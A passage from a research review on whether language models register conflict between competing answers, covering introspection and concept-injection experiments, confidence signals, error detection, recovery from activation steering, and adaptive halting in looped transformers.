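Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, came closest to such a test. People do better on a conflict trial when it follows another conflict trial, and Hu looked for the same improvement in 13 vision-language models. Hu showed each model pictures of two colour names printed in coloured ink and asked for both ink colours in exactly two words. When the second name didn't match its ink, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct ink colour a higher probability if the first name was also mismatched. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, named every colour correctly in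 all conditions, so the task was probably too easy for it to show the effect.

The two words in a picture never shared a colour, either as word or as ink, so repetition cannot explain the effect here, though it might in early experiments on people. However, the models received both words at once, whereas people see one trial after another. A picture with two mismatched words contains more conflict from the start, so the effect may not depend on one item following another.

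Hu then looked inside InternVL 3.5 4B, using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that tend to be active together. One group, in layers 24 and 25, was more active when both words were mismatched than when only the second was. Hu set these features to zero and counted the errors on the second word:

| First word | Second word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
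| Matched | Mismatched | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Mismatched | Mismatched | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features hardly changed errors on matched second words, so the model needs them mainly when word and ink disagree. This evidence is causal, but it does not show that the features monitor conflict. If they carried the adjustment from the first word to the second, removing them should have made the two rows more alike. The gap between the rows grew from 15 to 38 percentage points, although the ratio of the error rates fell from 7 to about 3. The features may instead help the model name the ink colour despite the conflicting word, which would make them part of control.

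These features may also do something more general. Hu found that they were active in many unrelated contexts and had no clear interpretation. Without them, the model sometimes repeated the word "ink" instead of naming the second colour, which it had never done before. Removing features with a general role could do the most damage on the hardest items even if the features had nothing to do with conflict. Removing a similar number of unrelated features would have helped test this, but Hu doesn't report that comparison.

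Hu also warns that conflict may help a model understand the task. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or to name the ink. If the ink is blue, the answer "blue" is correct only if the task is to name the ink. With that answer in its context, the model could do better on the next colour because the task is clearer, without having registered any conflict. An experiment could separate these explanations by first giving every model a few mismatched examples with correct answers, so that the task is equally clear in all conditions.

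## Can a model read its own conflict signal?

A probe can pick up contradictions from a model's activations, but researchers train the probe and researchers read its score. Whether the model itself detects the conflict is a further question, and "detect" can mean three things:

- Researchers can decode the conflict, for example with a probe.
- The model can report the conflict. It states that two answers are competing, and it would not have said so otherwise.
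- The model's later processing depends on the conflict. Because of the signal, it weighs the evidence differently, changes its answer or writes a longer trace.

None of these guarantees another. A model can spend more computation on a conflict only if its later processing depends on that conflict, but it does not have to report it. But reports are easier to collect, so they make up much of the evidence.

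### The test of privileged access

Suppose a prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, and the model replies that this contradicts what it learned. A reader who knows some geography could spot the error from the text alone, so the reply does not show that the model read its own activations. Philosophers use "privileged access" for ways of knowing one's own mind that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version for language models. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can work out that quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only the input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

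Work by Song and colleagues on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, illustrates the test. Models could report their own temperature with some success, which looked like introspection. But they generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

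Other results are mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of what the first one did. But models' judgements about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

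In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that privileged access is not enough for introspection. A model also uses its internal states when it classifies the sentiment of a review, and that isn't usually called introspection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Conflict monitoring requires less. The monitoring unit in Botvinick and colleagues' simulation has no concept of a response or a competition, but its signal is enough to adjust control.

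A model without privileged access to its own representations could still reread the prompt, find a contradiction and think for longer. But it would miss conflicts that don't appear in the text, such as two incompatible versions of a fact in its memory.

### Confidence and uncertainty

Much of the earlier work tested whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that they can do this better than chance. In one method, the model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true, and the probability it gives to "true" serves as its confidence. In another, researchers train the model to predict, before it answers, the probability that it knows the answer. As with high entropy, a low probability from either method could reflect conflict or ignorance.

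Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty from repeated answers:

1. Software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choices.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Leeds" and "She studied at Leeds" count as one.
3. The software adds up the probability of each group, or simply counts its members, and computes the entropy of the groups.

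If six of ten answers name Leeds and four name York, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten name different universities, it is 3.32 bits. Two remembered answers can therefore produce a lower value than wild guessing. But a model that doesn't know the answer and always guesses Oxford has an entropy of zero, and on a yes-or-no question both conflict and ignorance can give 1 bit. The number and size of the groups are more informative than the entropy, since two large groups suggest conflict and many small ones suggest ignorance. The software computes semantic entropy, so the model has no access to the result unless someone puts it in the prompt.

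Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. Liu and colleagues' survey reports that models are often overconfident, and that even leading ones mostly fail to express the uncertainty present in their own repeated answers. Telling a model in its instructions that it has good metacognition improved this considerably. Longer reasoning does not reliably help. Sha and colleagues found that long traces raised accuracy but made the models' confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. A related ability seems to be improving. Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could describe how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, but GPT-4o could not.

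Stated confidence also uses a single scale, so it doesn't distinguish conflicting evidence (dissonance) from a lack of evidence (vacuity). A model that says it is 50 percent sure would also have to say which of these is the reason, and that claim would have to be tested separately.

### A signal that can disagree with the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for a confidence signal that could be evidence against the answer a model had just given. The probabilities that produce an answer cannot provide this evidence if the model always picks the most probable token. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again.

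When asked to check its answers, the model rejected 32 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the correct ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did (0.74). A linear probe predicted this better (0.96), using activations from the line break right after the answer, before the model reached the request to check.

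To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the representation of the answer with an average. This left the model almost unable to detect errors, with d′, the usual measure of detection, falling from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 is chance. When they restored the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 30, d′ rose to 0.89. Removing only the line break's activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. The model's verdict therefore depends on an internal evaluation of the answer. The model also changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27 percent of those it had accepted.

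This is good evidence that later processing depends on an internal signal, but the signal concerns errors. It could reflect a conflict between the chosen answer and a better one, or a lack of support for the chosen answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that their probe's direction was almost unrelated to that of a probe for whether the model knows the answer. This makes it less likely that the signal only measures ignorance, although probes with unrelated directions can still give correlated scores.

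Another of their results comes closer to separating the two. If a model gives a wrong answer and can correct it without help, the right answer was probably already in its memory. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence and other visible signals did not predict which changes would succeed. A probe at the line break predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61, and did better in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.77. The activations may therefore distinguish errors where the model has the right answer stored from errors where it doesn't, even though its output does not show the difference.

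The experiments do not establish privileged access. Another model could also judge from the text alone whether an answer fits a question.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A more direct way to test a report is to change the model's internal state and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026) did this with concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025. He recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for ordinary text. He then added the difference to the residual stream while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

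When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named it about 20 percent of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero. In some cases, the model reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it cannot have inferred the injection from its own output. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

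Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can detect conflict. The experimenters put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal state, and that comparison seems to have affected what it wrote.

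Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The rates exclude incoherent replies, and with so few control trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. This would be enough for a conflict monitor, since the energy of two competing answers measures how much they compete without identifying them.

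But injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with other odd suggestions. At one of the settings where detection worked best, it said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected real injections more often than it agreed with either suggestion, so a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain the detections. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

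To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "a change to the text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models may therefore be sensitive to any irregularity, not specifically to changes in their activations. The source of an irregularity may not matter much for deciding when to spend more computation, but the signal must distinguish a conflict between answers from other irregularities. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

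Training can greatly improve the reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which models given light additional training were tested on injected concepts that the training had not covered. They detected up to 95.5 percent of the injections, named 71.2 percent, and raised no false alarms. The training may have brought out an ability the models already had or built a detector for this one task. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report low-level internal signals, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

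### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people see a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in 2025. They used a probe to sort sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produced, showed the models examples with the group labels, and asked them to label new sentences. The models' accuracy was well above chance. They could also produce activations of the requested kind, for example along a direction linked to moral and immoral acts.

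However, a model could recognise that one group contains kind acts and the other cruel ones. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by training the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that the sentences within each group no longer shared a meaning. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. Either the models had relied on the content of the sentences, or they can read only directions with a clear meaning.

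Aoki and colleagues tested control without this clue. A model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score based on its activations, without being told what the score measured. In 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, the results differed significantly in the expected direction, but all the effects were small. On the sentiment dataset, the activations drifted the same way even when the scores were random. The test was demanding because a fixed sentence leaves little room for the activations to vary, so a failure does not show that models lack control in easier settings.

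### Monitoring which answer dominates

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to competing answers. A typical prompt cites an encyclopedia for the claim that the capital of France is New York, then asks for the capital. As the model writes a reasoning trace and a final answer, the researchers measure how strongly its activations represent "Paris" and "New York". They call these competing representations beliefs.

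To measure a belief, they take the model's internal state h at one token i and one layer ℓ and insert it into a separate run with the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. If the model then writes about Paris, the state counts as containing Paris. They repeat this for every token of the trace g and for L layers, and compute the belief's dominance as the share of states that contain it:

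BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens in the trace, and ψ is 1 if the state contains belief b and 0 otherwise. With 100 tokens and 20 layers, there are 2,000 states. If 900 of them contain Paris and 300 contain New York, the scores are 0.45 and 0.15, and Paris leads by 0.30.

In Gemma-3-27B, the right answer's score led the wrong answer's by 0.45 on plain questions. A false statement in the prompt put the wrong answer ahead by 0.35, while a neutral mention of the wrong answer ("New York is a city") only reduced the right answer's lead to 0.34. In Llama-3.3-70B, a false statement reduced the lead from 0.61 to 0.21. A small lead doesn't by itself show conflict, because both scores could be low, but two high scores would fit the definition well.

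The scores also have some connection to the final answer. When the researchers strengthened the belief the model had not chosen, the logits shifted towards it in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. These figures include shifts too small to change the answer.

To test monitoring, the researchers divided the dominance scores into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label others. On factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing. On a second task, about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39 to 43 percent of the time and Llama barely exceeded chance.

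Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the labels on factual questions without any access to the models' processing. The classifiers received only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "New York", before the first layer had combined them with the rest of the prompt. They did at least as well as the models:

| Dominance score to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
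|---|---|---|
| Right answer, Llama | 46% | 50% |
| False answer, Llama | 54% | 55% |
| Right answer, Gemma | 48% | 57% |
| False answer, Gemma | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that the models could have relied on the names, but not that they did, since the classifiers had many more training examples than the 30 each model saw. A well-known city may tend to dominate an obscure one, and a model could learn that from the examples without using its own internal state.

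Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran a causal test. They injected a state containing the false answer into Gemma while it was labelling a question, and left the text unchanged. Gemma then predicted high dominance for that answer on 47 percent of questions, up from 17 percent. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model was working from the names, strengthening one of them would have the same effect.

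The dominance scores came from earlier runs, in which the model had reasoned and answered. In the labelling task, the model was therefore predicting the result of such a run rather than describing a competition under way. This makes the experiment better evidence about whether models can anticipate which answer will win than about whether they register conflict as it happens. The experiment also did not test whether the model used its predictions to change how it reasoned.

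### What models write when a document contradicts their memory

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked whether a model's own account of such a conflict reflects how it reached its answer. The experiment used 200 factual questions and eight models, two of which were versions of others in the group with reasoning mode switched on. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible but false answer. In one version of the experiment, the model answered before seeing the document. In another, the model was instructed to rely on its own knowledge. The models wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer.

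In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one version and rejected it in the other. If the traces explained these decisions, they should have differed noticeably between the two versions. On a standard measure of text similarity, these pairs of traces averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer. They were therefore 96 percent as similar, or 95 percent after subtracting the baseline of 0.140 for traces on unrelated questions.

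One pair of traces concerned Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. In both, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one trace it then said that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim. Most of each trace consisted of facts about the man that did not depend on the decision. Measures of this kind also respond more to the topic of a text than to a single "not", so the sentence that states the decision may barely affect the score. The 96 percent shows that most of a trace is a poor guide to how the model resolved the conflict, but it does not show that the whole trace is unrelated to the outcome.

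For opposite decisions, the traces that reasoning models write before their visible reply were somewhat less similar than the explanations in the reply (0.709 against 0.787). The difference came mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash and is based on few cases. Only GPT-4o's explanations clearly changed with its answer, in 12 pairs.

Confidence ratings were slightly more informative. For obscure subjects, models gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the fact before seeing the document. The correlation was 0.134, so knowledge accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in confidence. Differences in how well known the subjects were could not explain this, because they had no relation to confidence within the obscure group. Confidence was more strongly linked to decisions. On obscure subjects, the average rating was 2.98 when the models followed the document, 3.70 when they hedged or gave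 some other answer, and 4.42 when they kept to the correct answer. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the widest range of ratings, but across all conditions they had almost no relation to its decisions.

Jeripity Venkata recommends that people monitoring models pay attention to confidence rather than to the argument. However, low confidence may be the wrong sign of conflict, because a document can conflict with a model's memory only if the model knows the fact, and the models were more confident when they did. A strong memory may settle the conflict quickly, but a low rating still seems to indicate ignorance more than competition between the memory and the document. The models also gave their ratings after writing their reasoning, so an observer might have been able to guess the ratings by reading it.

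### Recovering from artificial steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed a model off topic while it was writing and checked whether it recovered, rather than asking it about its internal states. This experiment covers more of the steps from conflict to extra computation than the others do, because a model that notices the problem may stop and restart its answer.

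The researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. At every token, they added a direction for an unrelated concept to the activations, strongly enough that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model marked where the answering model explicitly started again and scored each attempt. For example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and tried again, and its score rose from 0 to 75.

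Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of responses, and in 3.8 percent of all responses its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved in this way less than 1 percent of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. When Llama was also instructed to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7 percent of responses.

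The model could have detected the disturbance in its activations or recognized from its own text that it had gone off topic. To separate these possibilities, the researchers gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as if it had just written them. In a matched comparison, the unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases and the steered model in 2 to 3 percent. Reading the text is therefore enough to cause a restart. When the unsteered model tried to correct itself, it succeeded about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the steered model.

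By Lindsey's criteria, a model that works out its state from its own output is not introspecting. But the output has to affect the model's activations before it can change what the model does next, and McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features involved in this process. These features responded differently depending on whether an answer fitted the question. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and left the quality of first attempts almost unchanged. Removing a random set of similar features did not reduce successful recoveries. Later processing therefore depends partly on the 26 features, although some may help produce the correction rather than detect the problem.

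Reading the text also doesn't fully explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. The researchers scored steered continuations for relevance. The scores were 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The experiment doesn't show whether the correction works better because of its wording or because something inside the model now counteracts the steering.

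Steering plausibly creates conflict, since the question is about one topic and the added direction pushes the model toward another. But McKenzie and colleagues did not measure whether representations of both topics were strongly active just before a restart. A test of conflict monitoring would have to vary how strongly the two compete while keeping the visible text the same, and check whether the frequency of restarts changes with it.

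The researchers also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of responses that go off topic, admit the mistake and start again. Training on more of these examples made the model restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

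## Networks that decide how long to compute

When Llama-3.3-70B restarts an answer, it spends more computation by writing more text, but each token still passes through the same number of layers. Some networks can also vary the computation they spend on a single token. They stop when an internal quantity reaches a threshold. The designers specify how the network computes that quantity, so it is easier to check whether it is related to conflict.

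### Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and normally updates its internal state once per item. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets the network repeat the update on the same item before moving on. After each update, an extra unit computes a halting probability from the state. The network stops once these probabilities add up to at least 0.99.

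Suppose the halting probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7:

1. After the first step, the total is 0.1, so the network continues.
2. After the second step, the total is 0.4, so it continues.
3. After the third step, the total is 1.1, so it stops.
4. The weights of the three steps have to add up to 1. The third step therefore gets the remaining 0.6 instead of 0.7.
5. The network averages the three states with these weights: s = 0.1 s₁ + 0.3 s₂ + 0.6 s₃. It averages the three outputs in the same way.

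Left to itself, the network would tend to compute for as long as possible, so Graves added a penalty. The ponder cost is the number of steps N plus the remainder R, the weight of the last step:

ρ = N + R = 3 + 0.6 = 3.6

Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times the ponder cost, where τ sets how heavily the network is penalised for computing longer. The number of steps is a whole number, so training cannot lower it gradually, but it can lower R by raising the earlier halting probabilities. If the first two probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.6, the network stops after two steps and the ponder cost falls to 2.6.

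In one experiment, the network saw up to 64 binary digits at once and had to determine whether the number of ones was odd. Without the method, it was wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the penalty on computation time, τ, was low enough, errors fell below 5 percent, and the successful networks took more steps when there were more digits. But the number of steps did not always match the difficulty of the input. In a logic task, some networks took more than ten steps on the easiest inputs, which required a single operation. The results also depended heavily on τ, which Graves had to choose by hand.

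In another experiment, which bears more directly on conflict, networks that predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time took extra steps at spaces, and more at commas and full stops. They took no extra steps on ID numbers, although the entropy of their predictions was high there. More computation cannot make arbitrary digits predictable, so training did not reward extra steps there. The halting unit could therefore distinguish some uncertainty that computation reduces from some that it does not, which entropy alone cannot do. For the same reason, a network trained this way might stop early on a conflict it cannot resolve.

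### Later designs

In *PonderNet* (2021), Banino, Balaguer and Blundell criticised the earlier method as unstable and too sensitive to how heavily training penalises extra steps. Their halting value is the probability that the network stops at a step if it has not stopped already. Values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 give a 10 percent chance of stopping at the first step, 27 percent at the second and 44 percent at the third, with 19 percent left for later steps. Training scores each step's prediction separately and weights the scores by these probabilities, instead of scoring a blend of the predictions.

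Other designs save computation in standard transformers. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. CALM, from 2022, stops at an earlier layer when the model is confident enough, and Mixture-of-Depths, from 2024, chooses which layers to use for each token. Neither can run a token through more layers than the model has. Mixture-of-Depths' designers also fix its total computation during training, so it can move computation from easy tokens to hard ones but cannot increase the total.

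### Looped transformers and two ways to stop

A looped transformer passes its state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can become deeper without more weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs in a loop, and two more layers produce the prediction. With 32 loops, the state passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with different loop counts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model solved none with one loop and 42 percent with 32 loops. On a test of everyday sentence completion, it came close to its best score after eight loops.

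This model can stop by a convergence test, which requires no training. After each loop, software compares the new next-token probabilities p with the previous ones q, using a measure called the KL divergence:

D = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The model stops when D, which measures how much the answer probabilities change between loops, falls below 0.0005. A stable conflict between answers therefore doesn't keep it running. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.50. If another loop changes them to 0.52 and 0.48, D is 0.0008 and the model continues. If it changes them to 0.51 and 0.49, D is 0.0002 and the model stops, although the two answers are still almost tied.

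Geiping and colleagues found that the model took an average of 3.5 more loops per token for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The test measured only how long the predictions took to settle, and the two sets of questions also differ in subject and wording, so the extra loops may not reflect competing moral considerations. Some internal states never settled. The state for the token "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette followed a repeating orbit, and nothing suggests that two answers were competing there.

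The other way to stop is a learned halting head, also called an exit gate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used one in Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their whole stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, the gate computes the probability of stopping from the state h:

λ = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model stops when the total probability of having stopped reaches a threshold, which the person running the model can set.

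Like a linear probe, the gate computes a weighted sum of activations. Unlike a probe's score, which goes to a researcher, the gate's score determines whether the model computes further. If that score rose or fell with conflict, the model would be using a conflict signal to control its computation, as the third and fourth of the five links require.

Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the model and rewarded it for spreading the stopping probability over all four loops. Without this reward, the probability would have collapsed onto the last loop. In the second, they froze the model and trained the gate to predict whether another loop would reduce the prediction error. If the error falls by I, the target probability of continuing is

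σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

An error reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. No reduction gives 0.44, the lowest possible target, because the formula treats any increase in error as no reduction. The gate therefore learns something close to the value of computation for the next loop.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the model scored 66 percent at an average of 2.5 loops, about two points more than without the second stage. A rule that stopped when the state barely changed scored within one or two points of the trained gate, so it provided most of the gate's benefit on this test.

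Running more loops sometimes lowered accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger reasoning version of Ouro scored 70 percent with three loops, 65 percent with four (the number used in training) and 39 percent with eight.

### Whether depth follows difficulty

Nobody knows exactly how much computation an ordinary sentence requires, so Moosa and colleagues used tasks of known complexity, including arithmetic with 3 to 16 operations and tracing dependencies through graphs of different sizes. They trained small looped models without information about how hard each problem was. The models learned to use more loops on more complex problems.

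On a set of standard algorithmic problems, the models used more loops for larger inputs, but their accuracy fell sharply at sizes missing from the training data. On word problems, an adapted Llama model's accuracy fell from 46 percent to 24 percent when one clause was added and to 6 percent when two were added, while its average number of loops stayed at about six. The model did not detect the added difficulty, or at least did not respond by computing for longer.

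One of their experiments comes close to testing for conflict. The models learned an artificial language in which the beginning of a sentence can have several grammatical structures. They assigned more loops at points where the number of possible structures grew, with correlations of 0.67 for one design and 0.46 for the other. Incompatible readings of a sentence are a plausible source of conflict. But a conventional parser also does more arithmetic at these points, and the number of loops correlated about as strongly with the amount of arithmetic. The design with the stronger correlation chose its number of loops before running any, so it could not have been responding to a conflict that arose during them.

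In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found that learned gates gave more loops to tokens with high prediction error in ordinary text. This is evidence that the gates track difficulty, but little evidence that they track conflict, because a token can be hard to predict when several continuations have strong support, when none does, or when the right one requires a long calculation.

Ouro's gate varies the number of loops less than its design suggests. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that most tokens stopped after two or three loops, usually the same number as the token before. They trace this to the reward for spreading the stopping probability across loops, which applied to each token separately, so even a comma was pushed to keep some probability on every loop. Their fix applies the reward to the average over all tokens,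 so that a quarter of the tokens can stop after each loop with near certainty. In models with 160 million parameters, this made the number of loops vary much more between tokens. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that stopped early were easy ones such as commas and spaces.

Still, even Ouro's limited variation helps. Across six difficult benchmarks, Mishra and colleagues measured an average score of 48.9 percent when the larger reasoning model always ran two loops, and 58.5 percent when the gate let some tokens go deeper, for an average of 2.3 loops. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that on GSM8K, choosing when to stop separately for each token gave higher accuracy than a fixed depth at every average number of loops, both for Ouro with its gate and for the model of Geiping and colleagues. The stopping rules must be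 picking out some tokens that benefit from more computation, but we can't tell from these comparisons what those tokens have in common.

### Learned gates against simple readouts

A looped model produces a prediction after every loop, so software can also stop it with a simple rule based on those predictions. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) calls such rules readouts. Confidence readouts use the prediction's entropy, the probability of the leading answer, or the margin between the two highest logits. Convergence readouts use how much the prediction or the internal state changes between loops.

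Popescu and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic with up to ten operations. Some models had a learned gate, while for the others training gave each loop a fixed weight, higher for the early loops. To reach 95 percent accuracy, the models without a gate needed 1.4 loops on average when they stopped once the margin was large enough. The best model with a gate needed 2.8 under comparable conditions.

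The gate's weakness came mostly from its effect on training. Its stopping probabilities also determined how strongly training improved the prediction at each loop, so a gate that rarely stopped early left the early predictions poor. To test this explanation, the researchers froze the trained models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on a model trained with a fixed weight for each loop's prediction, but hardly improved on the old gate in a model trained with a gate.

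The type of readout also mattered. In one model trained with fixed weights, the margin rule kept accuracy at 100 percent with 1.26 loops. Waiting for the predictions to stop changing took 2.32 loops, and waiting for the internal state to stop moving took 5.80, both with slightly lower accuracy. So confidence and change are different signals, even on the same problems. On Ouro, neither gates nor readouts were clearly better. In twelve comparisons, the best readout was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three.

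### When halting heads fail to save computation

In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and up to eight loops. For one set of models, training scored a weighted blend of the states from all loops, much as in Graves's method. The halting heads in these models predicted an average of fewer than four loops per token, but tokens actually went through an average of 7.6 to 7.9.

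The gap arises because the model stops when the accumulated probability reaches 90 percent, not at the average number of loops. Suppose a head puts a third of its probability on the first loop and 18 percent on the eighth and last. The average may be only 3.7 loops, but the first seven loops account for 82 percent of the probability, so the model runs all eight.

Lowering the threshold made tokens stop earlier, but it also made the predictions much worse. Once the heads saved more than about one loop, a model of the same size without a head did better with the same fixed number of loops. Training had improved the blend without testing the state from a single loop on its own. When Wu and colleagues used only the last state instead of the blend, the error rose by almost as much as the difference in error between their smallest and largest models.

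The researchers then trained models of up to 770 million parameters with the method from *PonderNet*, which scores every loop, and added a strong penalty to favour stopping early. These models ran about three loops per token and slightly outperformed the model without a head at the same average number of loops. To test whether it mattered which tokens got more loops, the researchers kept the same loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random. This removed about two-fifths of the models' lead. The heads had therefore learned something about which tokens need more computation, although much of the advantage came from generally better predictions after few loops.

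### Why a batch waits for its slowest token

Most of that lead disappeared when the models generated text in batches. Servers usually process many texts at once because their chips are most efficient that way. If a server is writing 32 texts, each pass produces the next token for all of them and continues until the token that needs the most loops is finished. If one token in ten needs all eight loops, and the tokens are independent, about 97 percent of passes run all eight.

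A conflict in one conversation could slow down the other 31 in a batch of 32, because the batch keeps looping until its last token stops. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, tokens stopped after 2.8 loops on average, but a batch of 32 ran for 4.4. In the larger Ouro model, individual tokens skipped about 10% of the loops, while a batch skipped about 1%.

Servers can avoid some of this waiting. Because every loop uses the same weights, a token in its first loop can share a pass with a token in its third, and a new token can take the place of one that has stopped. Mishra and colleagues built a prototype that instead keeps a separate queue for each loop and processes tokens from the same queue together. A token that stops early also leaves no information from the loops it skipped, which later tokens need for attention. Several of these systems substitute the information from the last loop the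 token completed.

### Conflict, difficulty or change

Imagine two situations. In one, a model has strong evidence for two answers, which remain evenly matched from loop to loop. In the other, it has no evidence for either. The main stopping signals should behave as follows:

| Signal | What it measures | Stable tie with strong evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence test | Change between loops | Stop | Stop |
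| Entropy or margin | How close the leading answers are | Continue | Continue |
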